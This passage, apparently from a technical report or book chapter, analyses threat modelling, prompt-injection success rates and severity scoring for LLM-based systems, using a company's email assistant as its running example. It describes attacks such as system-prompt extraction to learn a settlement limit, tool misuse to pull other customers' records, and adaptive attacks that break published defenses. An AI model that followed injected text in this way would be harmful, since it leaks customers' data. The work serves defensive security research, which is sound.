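Inventors of methods tend to demonstrate them on systems of their own choosing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues instead applied three existing methods to one small company's system, the one that turns customers' emails into market reports. They searched the research literature in June 2025, which gave them 337 candidates, and narrowed these to eight. The search admitted only work from established venues, which would rule out blog posts such as Huang's. They chose three methods aimed at systems with generative AI:

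- The AI-as-a-Service framework uses data-flow diagrams and supplies STRIDE-based threat lists for four groups of assets, namely data, model, environment and process.
- ADMIn, short for "Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input", supplies a set of known attacks for each of the three targets in its name.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool. It adds symbols for AI assets such as prompts and pretrained models, and draws threats from public catalogs.

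The researchers analyzed only the processes that use a model and the flows into and out of them. They counted three such processes but analyzed four, which read PDF attachments, process emails, prepare customer records and generate reports. They checked the results against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, security practitioners' list of the main risks in software that uses language models.

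| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found in all four processes | Found in all four processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found in all four processes | Found in three outgoing flows | Found in both |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found in processes and incoming flows | Found in processes and incoming flows | Found in incoming and outgoing flows |
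| Improper output handling (using output without checking it) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency (giving a model more power or independence than is safe) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage (revealing the company's standing instructions) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in searching documents by meaning) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
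| Misinformation (false output that people believe) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption (using up computing time or money) | Found for attachments and reports | Found for attachments and reports | Found for attachments and reports |

Of the nine categories that applied, the AI-as-a-Service framework found three and the other two methods found four each. All three missed the same five.

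The totals differ only on prompt injection, and that difference is less clear than the table suggests. The AI-as-a-Service list includes evasion attacks, which manipulate an input to change the model's behavior or get around the intended processing. This is close to a definition of prompt injection, but the researchers did not count it. They were more lenient with poisoning, because the list covers poisoned models but not poisoned data, and they counted STRIDE's tampering category as covering poisoned data. They say they left a category blank whenever the match was not clear enough, and they acknowledge that their interpretation may have affected the results.

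The scope of the analysis may explain another miss, improper output handling. This threat does its damage in the part that receives the model's output, and the researchers did not analyze parts that don't use a model. Their abstract calls traditional methods such as STRIDE insufficient for these systems, but they did not apply plain STRIDE. The practitioner who applied it to the email assistant found that a reply might reveal the company's instructions, a threat that OWASP calls system prompt leakage and that all three newer methods missed.

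Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the methods and their results, and rated each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities. ThreatFinderAI was rated best on all seven, including the effort of regular use. All three methods got their lowest ratings for finding threats that involve people. The researchers point out that this matches the gaps in the table, but the developers had just read the table, so some agreement was likely.

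One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have caught data leakage through cloud services on its own. So these developers learned something new even from incomplete lists. They also asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to their ticketing system. Nobody on the team had used the methods, though, so the ratings are first impressions.

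The researchers warn that results from one system may not carry over to others. The scoring is also limited because it credits a method for finding prompt injection whenever the method lists it at a process, whether or not an injection would succeed there. Nobody attacked the system to see which threats were real.

### Missing entries and missing distinctions

Two faults could explain why every method missed the five categories. Sometimes the diagram contains everything an analyst needs to see the threat, but the list of threats omits it, and adding it solves the problem. In other cases, the diagram cannot show the threat, and an analyst with a longer list would still have to look for the facts elsewhere.

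An analyst can miss system prompt leakage because the list of threats has no entry for it. Suppose the email assistant's instructions allow it to settle any complaint worth up to €200. A customer asks it to repeat everything it read before the email, learns the limit, and claims €199. The diagram already shows the instructions going into the model and the reply crossing the company's boundary, so an analyst whose list included replies that reveal the instructions would find the threat at once. ThreatFinderAI has a symbol for prompts, but the analysis that used it produced no such threat. Shostack would say the list already covered it, since he regards system prompt leakage as a case of information disclosure, one of the STRIDE categories.

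Excessive agency is harder to find. One version of the assistant might have a lookup tool that returns the record of any customer the model names. In another, the controlling program might pass the sender's address to the tool, which would return only the record that belongs to that address. The attacker could use the paragraph to obtain another customer's record only in the first version. Yet a practitioner would draw both versions identically, because they have the same processes, stores, flows and boundaries. The diagram shows that requests go to the lookup tool, but not whose records each request may reach or on whose behalf the model makes it.

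Someone defending Shostack's position could reply that data-flow diagrams never showed such rules. The diagram of a website where customers view their invoices is the same whether or not the site checks that the invoice belongs to the person viewing it. Analysts found the missing check by considering elevation of privilege at that process. The practitioner who applied STRIDE to the email assistant did list this threat under that heading, but already knew the attack. Someone who didn't know it would see a tool that correctly checks the credential on every request, and might move on to the next element.

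The reply is still fair, because a good question can make up for a gap in the diagram. Under over-reliance, PHANTOM-B has analysts consider what decisions the model makes and what it controls, and an analyst who followed this through at the lookup tool would find the difference between the two versions. Shostack is right that an ordinary diagram has room for a language model and everything connected to it. But the diagram leaves out the fact that matters most for this attack, which analysts could easily add by writing beside each flow whose authority it carries and which records it can reach.

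The study's other gaps divide in a similar way. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attribute the supply chain gap to both the threat lists and the notation, because none of the methods had elements for components such as third-party machine-learning libraries. Shostack's diagram shows the weights arriving from Hugging Face as an ordinary flow, which suggests that analysts can draw at least part of a supply chain if they remember to. Misinformation is more like excessive agency. If an employee must approve each reply before the assistant sends it, the diagram is the same whether the employee checks every fact or approves everything unread. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to record who is responsible for checking the model's output and where people might rely on it too much.

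### Starting from the losses

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organizations that they need both component-driven and system-driven views of risk. According to Tampere University's course page *More aspects of managing risks*, component-driven analysts examine technical parts and their vulnerabilities, while system-driven analysts examine the whole, including people and organizational processes, and begin with what the system is for and what must not happen. UKAuthority's *NCSC updates cyber risk management guidance* reports that the centre also offers a basic method, which is similar to the component-driven approaches of the main standards bodies and is not suitable for complex scenarios. This warning applies to a method for beginners and simple cases, not to component-driven analysis in general.

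System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a system-driven method. Safety engineers use it on things like aircraft, infusion pumps and braking systems. It treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which are people or programs that give commands and receive feedback. An accident can then come from an unsafe command in a system where nothing has broken. Applied to the email assistant, the analysis has four steps:

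1. The analyst names the losses and the hazards that lead to them. One loss is that a customer's private information reaches a stranger. The hazard is that the company sends a record to an address that doesn't belong to the person the record is about.
2. The analyst draws the controllers. The model controls lookups by requesting them, the controlling program controls what goes out, and the employees who write the instructions control the model.
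3. For each command, the analyst works out when it would be unsafe. Sending a reply is unsafe if the reply contains someone else's record, or if it goes out before a check has finished.
4. The analyst looks for ways this could come about. The attacker's paragraph is one. Two customers with the same name are another, and so is an employee who edits the instructions and deletes the line about privacy.

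The last two scenarios involve no attacker, so a STRIDE analyst would have little reason to look for them. The analyst can also turn the hazard into a constraint that the company must never send a record to an address that isn't its subject's. This constraint includes the relation between record and address that the data-flow diagram left out.

Researchers have begun to use STPA on systems with language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to a system whose models call other programs. The analysis includes the step where data scientists modify those models, and checks for six ways a command can go wrong, such as being absent, mistimed or out of sequence. A diagram of the running system might leave out the data scientists. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to study how people might lose control of the most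 advanced AI systems.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The tampered description is very close to indirect prompt injection, so an analyst can find this threat without a security checklist.

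These papers are demonstrations by people who favor the method. They show that an analyst can apply it to such systems, but not that it finds more threats than STRIDE. To test that, separate teams would have to apply the two methods to the same system. The closest evidence is the study by Tuma and colleagues. Its results favored starting from the valuable assets, but its teams still worked through a data-flow diagram, which contained no language model.

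STPA can also produce too much to review easily, even for a small system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with 5 components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. Exhaustive STRIDE analyses have the same problem. Analysts can overlook a loss as easily as a threat. If nobody at the company thinks of its settlement limit as worth protecting, the analysis will not lead to the customer who claims €199.

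STPA also has the analyst divide the system into parts and examine them in turn, but the parts are controllers and commands instead of processes and flows. This division suits the email assistant better, because the danger lies in which record the model requests and for whom. After finding the danger, the analyst still has to judge how often the model will follow the attacker's paragraph, and STPA is no more useful for that than STRIDE.

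## Estimating how often an exploit succeeds

To rate the attack on the email assistant, the practitioner needs to estimate how often the model would follow the attacker's paragraph. Testers usually express this as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated test procedure. People often quote the rate without the procedure, but it is almost useless on its own because one model can score 0.5 percent or 35 percent in the same test, depending on what the testers count.

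### What the percentage counts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a competition in which 464 people used indirect prompt injection to try to make agents built on 13 models take particular harmful actions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 271,588 attempts after removing duplicates. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2 percent of attempts, or 12.8 percent of submissions.

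Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of the 37 situations in the main rounds, or 35 percent. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent of attempts, and participants found at least one successful attack on it in each of the 37 situations.

The rate also depends on what counts as success. In most situations, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16 percent of attempts, but hid it well enough in only about half of those. The email assistant sends its reply straight to the attacker, who has no reason to want the attack hidden, so 16 percent would be the better estimate for that company.

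The success rate also depends on which attacks are used, even for the same model. When the researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5. In another Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, which used attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes as very strong, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time.

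In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues show how easily such differences mislead researchers. Their examples are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. One earlier study reported an 89 percent success rate for its own jailbreak and 31 percent for a rival. But that study's researchers collected 392 replies to each harmful request with their own method and picked the most promising, and collected only one with the rival method. If each try has a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful reply, 392 tries will produce at least one 98 percent of the time.

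They also sent Llama 2 7B, an older model, 160 plain requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each. With very random sampling, 83 percent of the requests got at least one reply that the judge counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study scored 88 percent on this model, although with a different judge.

The judge is often a language model, which can make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers break half the time. A judge that is right about 80 percent of the replies from each could still report 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, if it tends to raise false alarms on the first and miss successes on the second. False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. A judge that wrongly reports success in 1 percent of failed attacks would report a 1 percent success rate against a model that attackers never break. The email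 assistant's testers can avoid most of this problem, because ordinary code can check whether a reply contains a record that doesn't belong to the person receiving it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

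1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the attacker's paragraph works on the email assistant 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If five attackers each send 100 emails over a year, the company could truthfully report any of the following figures.

| Unit | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | The chance that one attack email works | 1% |
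| Per prompt | The chance that one wording works at least once in three tries | 3% |
| Per attacker | The chance that one attacker succeeds at least once in 100 emails | 63% |
| Per deployment, over a year | The chance that at least one of the five attackers succeeds | 99% |

On average, the company would send out five records a year. The first row is closest to what testers usually measure, but the company's customers would care about the last. To calculate the last row from the first, the practitioner needs to know how many attackers there will be and how persistent they are, which testing the model can't reveal.

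### Wordings that work every time

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But the average can also be 1 percent if one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do.

A tester who sends each of 100 wordings to the assistant 100 times would see about 100 successes in 10,000 emails, whether every wording works about 1% of the time or one wording always works and the rest never do. The successes would be scattered across the wordings in the first case and would all come from one wording in the second. A tester who sent each wording only once would see about one success in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

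An attacker could quickly tell whether every email has a 1 percent chance of working or one wording in 100 always works. In the first case, each record takes about 100 emails, so stealing 1,000 customers' records takes about 100,000, which gives the company plenty of time to notice. In the second, the attacker needs at most 100 emails to find the wording and then one email per record. The attacker could also sell the wording.

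Real models seem to fall between the two cases, and closer to the second than you would expect from the average success rates. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the model each had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models, although only 0.5 to 1.3 percent of all attempts on the Claude models had succeeded. One participant's template, with small changes, also worked in 21 of the competition's 41 situations and on 9 models.

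Differences in difficulty between the attacker's goals have the opposite effect on the formula. If half of the goals succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half never succeed, the average is still 1 percent. But after 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has achieved about 43 percent of them, not the 63 percent that the formula gives, because more attempts don't help with the impossible goals. If each goal has its own fixed chance, putting the average into the formula can only overestimate the share of goals that repeated attempts achieve.

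### Measurements with repeated attempts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured how repeated attempts raise the success rate of attacks on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the testers tried to make the agent do five things, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent after one attempt at each task and 80 percent after 25.

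Developers have also begun to report success rates by number of attempts in system cards, the documents they publish about how they tested a model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for two of its 2026 models, and the news site VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

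| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
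| Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, as expected if some goals are harder than others. Only the last two rows come from the same test, so the table doesn't show how much Anthropic's models improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. On that test, going from one attempt to 15 multiplied the success rate by about ten for both models.

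Other developers' models did much worse on it. Schneier reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 percent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, and 20.0 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later Anthropic models seem to have kept the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

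Safeguards outside the model also change the rate. Anthropic's lowered it from 78.6 to 57.1 percent for Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) notes that Anthropic tested its smaller Haiku 5.5 mostly without the safeguards it uses in its own products. A company that builds an assistant on a rented model may not have those safeguards, so it should check whether the rate with or without them applies.

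Extra attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1 mini. The method with the lower success rate on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts.

They explain this by giving each harmful request its own chance of success and modeling the spread of those chances with a beta distribution. If the distribution fits, the share of requests that still resist after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests are very hard to break. Each tenfold increase in attempts then multiplies that share by about the same factor. Using results from 100 attempts, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with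 12.04 for a simpler method.

The Decoder gives a success rate against Opus 4.5 of 33.6 percent after 10 attempts and 63 percent after 100, so the share of cases with no success fell from 66.4 to 37 percent, a factor of 0.56. If that factor held, about 21 percent would remain after 1,000 attempts. This is only a guess from two points, and the factor may still be changing, since it was 0.70 between the first attempt and the tenth.

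### What a clean test proves

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser. This result limits how high the true success rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper bound on p at 95 percent confidence, a tester sets this chance equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, a set of n tests would produce at least one success more than 95 percent of the time.

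For 129 scenarios, the bound is 3/129, or about 2.3 percent. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 percent would still pass all 129 tests about 27 percent of the time, so the result can't rule out the 1 percent rate that gave the email attacker a 63 percent chance of success in 100 attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 tests without a successful exploit.

The bound also assumes that the tested attacks resemble the ones the assistant will face, as if both were drawn at random from the same large collection. Attackers can break this assumption by rewriting their attacks after seeing the test results.

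Resistance to one set of attacks can reveal little about resistance to others. In one coding test, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the attack success rate. VentureBeat reports that an automated, adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03 percent of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09 percent with safeguards on. Chance can't account for this difference, because a model with a 7 percent rate would almost never resist 200 independent attempts. Either the newer model was more vulnerable in coding tasks, or it faced stronger attacks.

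### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

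Two of the defenses change the prompt to make the user's task, or the text the model should trust, stand out. Attacks from a fixed set of known ones succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defenses, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. Four other defenses use a second model to detect attacks. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and past the fourth 71 percent of the time.

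Knowing how a defense works helped the attacker but wasn't essential. Against one defense that relies partly on a hidden prompt, the researchers' automated attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of the defense and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge.

These high rates come from a search in which a program or a person tries an attack, sees the result and changes the attack. They therefore measure how often a determined attacker eventually succeeds, and the chance that a single email works could be much lower. The same applies to the results from more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of the tests, at least one person succeeded on every test, while the automated search succeeded on 69 percent. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defenses by these figures, because they tested each one largely in the way its inventors had.

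CAISI found a similar jump on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been one of the best models at resisting known attacks. The strongest known attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI's testers worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on some of the tasks. On tasks they had held back, the strongest of these succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces they weren't designed for.

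Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can fail to break a defense but can never prove it robust. This is a stricter standard than the 3/n bound, which only limits a success rate, and that rate means little when the attacker can switch to a different set of attacks. Still, a low success rate measured with skilled, adaptive attackers deserves more confidence than the same rate measured with a fixed list of attacks, because the attackers made a serious attempt to raise it.

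### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A company may process millions of ordinary emails for every thousand its testers try, so some failures will first appear in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. A model that refuses a request often has a small chance of complying if someone sends the same request again. The researchers estimate this chance for each test request, either from token probabilities or by repeating the request many times.

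They then plot the ten highest chances, on a transformed scale, against how rare such requests are. For many kinds of behavior the points lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to estimate the chance for the worst request among, say, 100,000. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate flood risk, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

When each request has its own probability of success, the earlier formula for the overall risk becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This risk can be high even when no single probability is.

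The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast of 1 percent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, a wide range for a practitioner choosing a rating. But when a test produces no failures, the 3/n bound gives only a maximum.

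These forecasts assume that requests in deployment resemble those in the test and that nobody adapts to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their method would work better for accidental leaks by the email assistant, such as when two customers share a name, than for the attacker's paragraph, because honest customers don't search for wording that causes a leak.

### A before-and-after figure

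Companies often justify a safeguard by reporting attacks' success rate before and after they add it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do this in the case study for their version of STRIDE. Their chatbot, which is unusually similar to the email assistant, answered questions about a made-up company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times. After they stripped formatting from the documents the model retrieved and put markers around each email so that the model would treat it as data, the overall success rate fell from 80 to 15 percent.

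The drop is large enough that the changes probably blocked many of these prompts, but the 15 percent is much harder to interpret. The paper doesn't say whether it is a share of the 50 prompts or of the 150 runs, and 15 percent of either is not a whole number. The category rates have the same problem, so the figures are presumably rounded. The paper also counted everything from drifting off the chatbot's permitted topics to revealing its standing instructions as a success, though these would do very different amounts of harm.

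The unit matters because it affects what an attacker could do next. If each run has an independent 15 percent chance, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds about 80 percent of the time, which was the chatbot's starting rate. If instead a few prompts work every time, an attacker who has one of them needs only one try. Running each prompt three times could have helped distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only the rates for each category.

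Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also do not report testing attacks written to beat the new safeguards. One of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke more than 95 percent of the time also uses markers, though to highlight the trusted text. An adaptive attacker might therefore succeed well over 15 percent of the time against this chatbot. The study does not report whether the chatbot still answered ordinary customers properly after the changes. The researchers call the study an initial validation and acknowledge that they tested only one chatbot, in a sandbox. They use the result to lower the attack's likelihood score from 4 to 2 out of 5, although how testers should turn a success rate into such a score is disputed.

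### Whether an attack has a probability at all

All these calculations treat p as a property of the assistant, like the chance that a pump fails in its first year. A critic could object that p also depends on attackers, who decide whether to attack, what to write and when to give up, and can change each decision when the defense changes. On this view, a likelihood for next year would depend on choices that nobody has made yet, so no number could describe it. Hernan and colleagues' warning about one-in-a-billion flaws supports the same objection.

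The objection is right about the yearly figure for the email assistant, which relied on an invented number of attackers. But a practitioner can make a more modest estimate of how often an attacker with certain knowledge and a certain number of attempts would succeed. Cryptographers similarly estimate how much computing an attack on an encryption scheme would take, not how likely anyone is to attempt one.

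Models can be compared by how much effort a successful attack takes, even when the likelihood of one can't be compared. In Gray Swan's competition, participants needed about 200 attempts per success on Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout. A company choosing between the two could use that comparison without knowing how many attackers it will face.

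The comparison with encryption is limited, though, because a more skilled attacker might need only five attempts where another needed 200, and nobody has a proof that rules this out. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because their participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and real attackers usually can't. That is reasonable for attackers of similar skill and persistence, but not for better ones. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not study how hard each defense was to break, but they say a defense that a cluster of graphics chips can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure in the way that encryption is.

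The company could also make an attack take more effort by limiting how many emails the assistant accepts from one sender, which reduces k in the formula without changing the model. Attackers can get around this limit by practicing elsewhere. Practicing on a weak model would probably not help them much, since none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download, worked on Opus 4.5 when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them. But if the company rents its model from a commercial service, the attacker can rent the same one, find an email that works there, and send the company only that email.

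## Turning a success rate into a severity rating

Suppose testers find that the attacker's paragraph works on 1 percent of the emails they send to the assistant. The practitioner still has to give the threat a severity rating, because developers use the rating to decide what to fix first. Three public schemes offer a way to rate severity, but none has a field for a success rate, so the practitioner has to fit it into a field meant for something else.

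### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a formula that turns a few judgments about a flaw into a score out of 10. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems with language models, still used version 3.1 because it was the most widely adopted.

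The base score in version 3.1 adds an exploitability part to an impact part. For the email assistant, a rater might choose these values:

- Attack vector is "network", because the attacker only needs to send an email (0.85).
- Attack complexity is "low" (0.77).
- Privileges required are "none", because anyone can write to the company (0.85).
- User interaction is "none", because no employee has to click on anything (0.85).

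Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The attack seriously harms confidentiality but does not affect integrity or availability, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. The two scores add up to 7.5 after rounding up, which is a high rating.

Only attack complexity depends much on reliability. The specification rates it low when the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high when the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. One of its examples of high complexity is trying repeatedly to win a race condition. The login-server flaw that took about 10,000 tries therefore has high complexity, but it still scores 8.1 because it gives the attacker full control. Rating the email assistant's attack complexity as high lowers its exploitability to 2.22 and its score to 5.9, which is medium.

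The right value for a 1 percent success rate depends on what produces it. If every email has the same small chance of working, the attacker is in much the same position as someone trying to exploit a race condition. If one wording in a hundred always works, the attacker can expect repeatable success after finding it. A rater who knows only the average can't tell which case applies. There are also only two values to choose from, so flaws that work 1 percent and 30 percent of the time could easily get the same score.

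Raters could disagree about the other values too.

| Judgment | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All values as above | | 7.5, high |
| Complexity is high | The paragraph usually fails | 5.9, medium |
| Privileges required are low | The attacker must be a registered customer | 6.5, medium |
| Confidentiality loss is low | Each email obtains only one record | 5.3, medium |
| Scope is changed | A flaw in the model exposes data that another system protects | 8.6, high |
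| Complexity is high and confidentiality loss is low | Both reasons above | 3.7, low |

Published ratings already show this disagreement. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) rate indirect prompt injection as low complexity with no user interaction. Moia and colleagues choose high complexity and required user interaction for an attack in which a hidden instruction makes an agent run the attacker's code. The resulting exploitability values are 3.9 and 1.6, respectively.

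Two other parts of CVSS partly account for reliability. Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment for the maturity of exploit code, which separates code that works in every situation from code that works in most, but it lowers a score by at most 9 percent. Version 4.0 adds a metric called attack requirements, which covers attacks that may need many attempts to succeed. That wording fits a 1 percent success rate better than anything in version 3.1. Applying the metric to the email assistant lowers its version 4.0 score from 8.7 to 8.2, which is still rated high. FIRST states that the base score measures severity, not risk, so it was never meant to represent likelihood.

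### The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes the Top 10 list for language models, also has a general rating method that includes likelihood. The rater scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9 and averages them, then does the same for four kinds of technical impact. An average below 3 is low, 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or higher is high. A grid combines the two levels into an overall rating.

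Suppose two raters score the email assistant. One rates prompt injection as a technique, which is well known and easy to try. The other rates the particular wording that works on this assistant, which the attacker still has to find.

| Likelihood factor | Rating the technique | Rating the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | 3 | 3 |
| Motive | 4 | 4 |
| Opportunity | 9 | 9 |
| Number of possible attackers | 9 | 9 |
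| Ease of discovery | 7 | 3 |
| Ease of exploit | 5 | 3 |
| Awareness of the flaw | 9 | 4 |
| Chance of escaping detection | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 6.75, high | 5.4, medium |

For impact, both might give 6 for a small amount of sensitive data, 0 each for integrity and availability, and 7 for accountability, because the company might be able to trace the sender. The average is 3.25, which is medium. On the grid, the overall rating is then high for the technique and medium for the wording.

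The success rate barely affects the result. A rater who changes "ease of exploit" from easy to difficult because of the 1 percent figure lowers the likelihood average by only a quarter of a point. Averaging also reduces the effect of how much data the attacker can steal. If the assistant could leak every record in a single reply, confidentiality would rise from 6 to 9, but the impact average would rise to 4.0, which is still medium. OWASP lets raters use business impact instead, which includes the number of people whose privacy the attack violates, and that would be the better choice here.

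Moia and colleagues applied both OWASP's method and CVSS to each threat in their review. OWASP's method usually gave the higher rating, and it rated six threats critical while CVSS rated none that high. They also multiplied OWASP's average likelihood and impact scores to see how the threats spread out. One threat with a product of 33.1 was rated medium and another with 24.4 was rated high, because OWASP's grid uses only the level of each score, and a likelihood of 6.5 counts as high while one of 5.8 counts as medium. They describe their scores as their own interpretations, for reference and not as exact measurements.

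### The AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP's newer scheme for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), starts from a CVSS 4.0 score. The project released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to the security vendor Spektion, the final score combines the CVSS base score, an agentic risk score, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The agentic risk score comes from ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent. Lakera's *Why we need OWASP's AIVSS* lists autonomy, memory, interactions with other agents and non-determinism among these factors.

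Non-determinism therefore raises the score. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a web guide to the scheme, describes the factor as whether the flaw shows up inconsistently, which makes it harder to detect. A defender may test an assistant, see it refuse and wrongly conclude that it is safe. But CVSS 4.0 lowers the score for the same inconsistency, because the attacker has to keep trying.

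When a rater applies both adjustments, they almost cancel out, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each of the ten factors can close a tenth of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, with the threat multiplier and mitigation factor left at 1. Suppose also that the email assistant gets four of the ten points for things such as sending replies without review. If its flaw worked every time, the score would be 8.7 + 0.4 × 1.3, or 9.2. A flaw that works only sometimes starts from 8.2 and gains a fifth point for non-determinism, which gives 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8, or 9.1. A developer therefore learns almost nothing about the flaw's reliability from the final score.

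OWASP's description of the scheme includes a caveat about ordinal scales. The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so the step from 0 to 0.5 need not equal the step from 0.5 to 1, and sums of such numbers are hard to interpret. Shostack made a similar criticism of DREAD. Despite the caveat, the scheme produces a decimal that people will compare with other decimals.

### Two studies of a healthcare assistant

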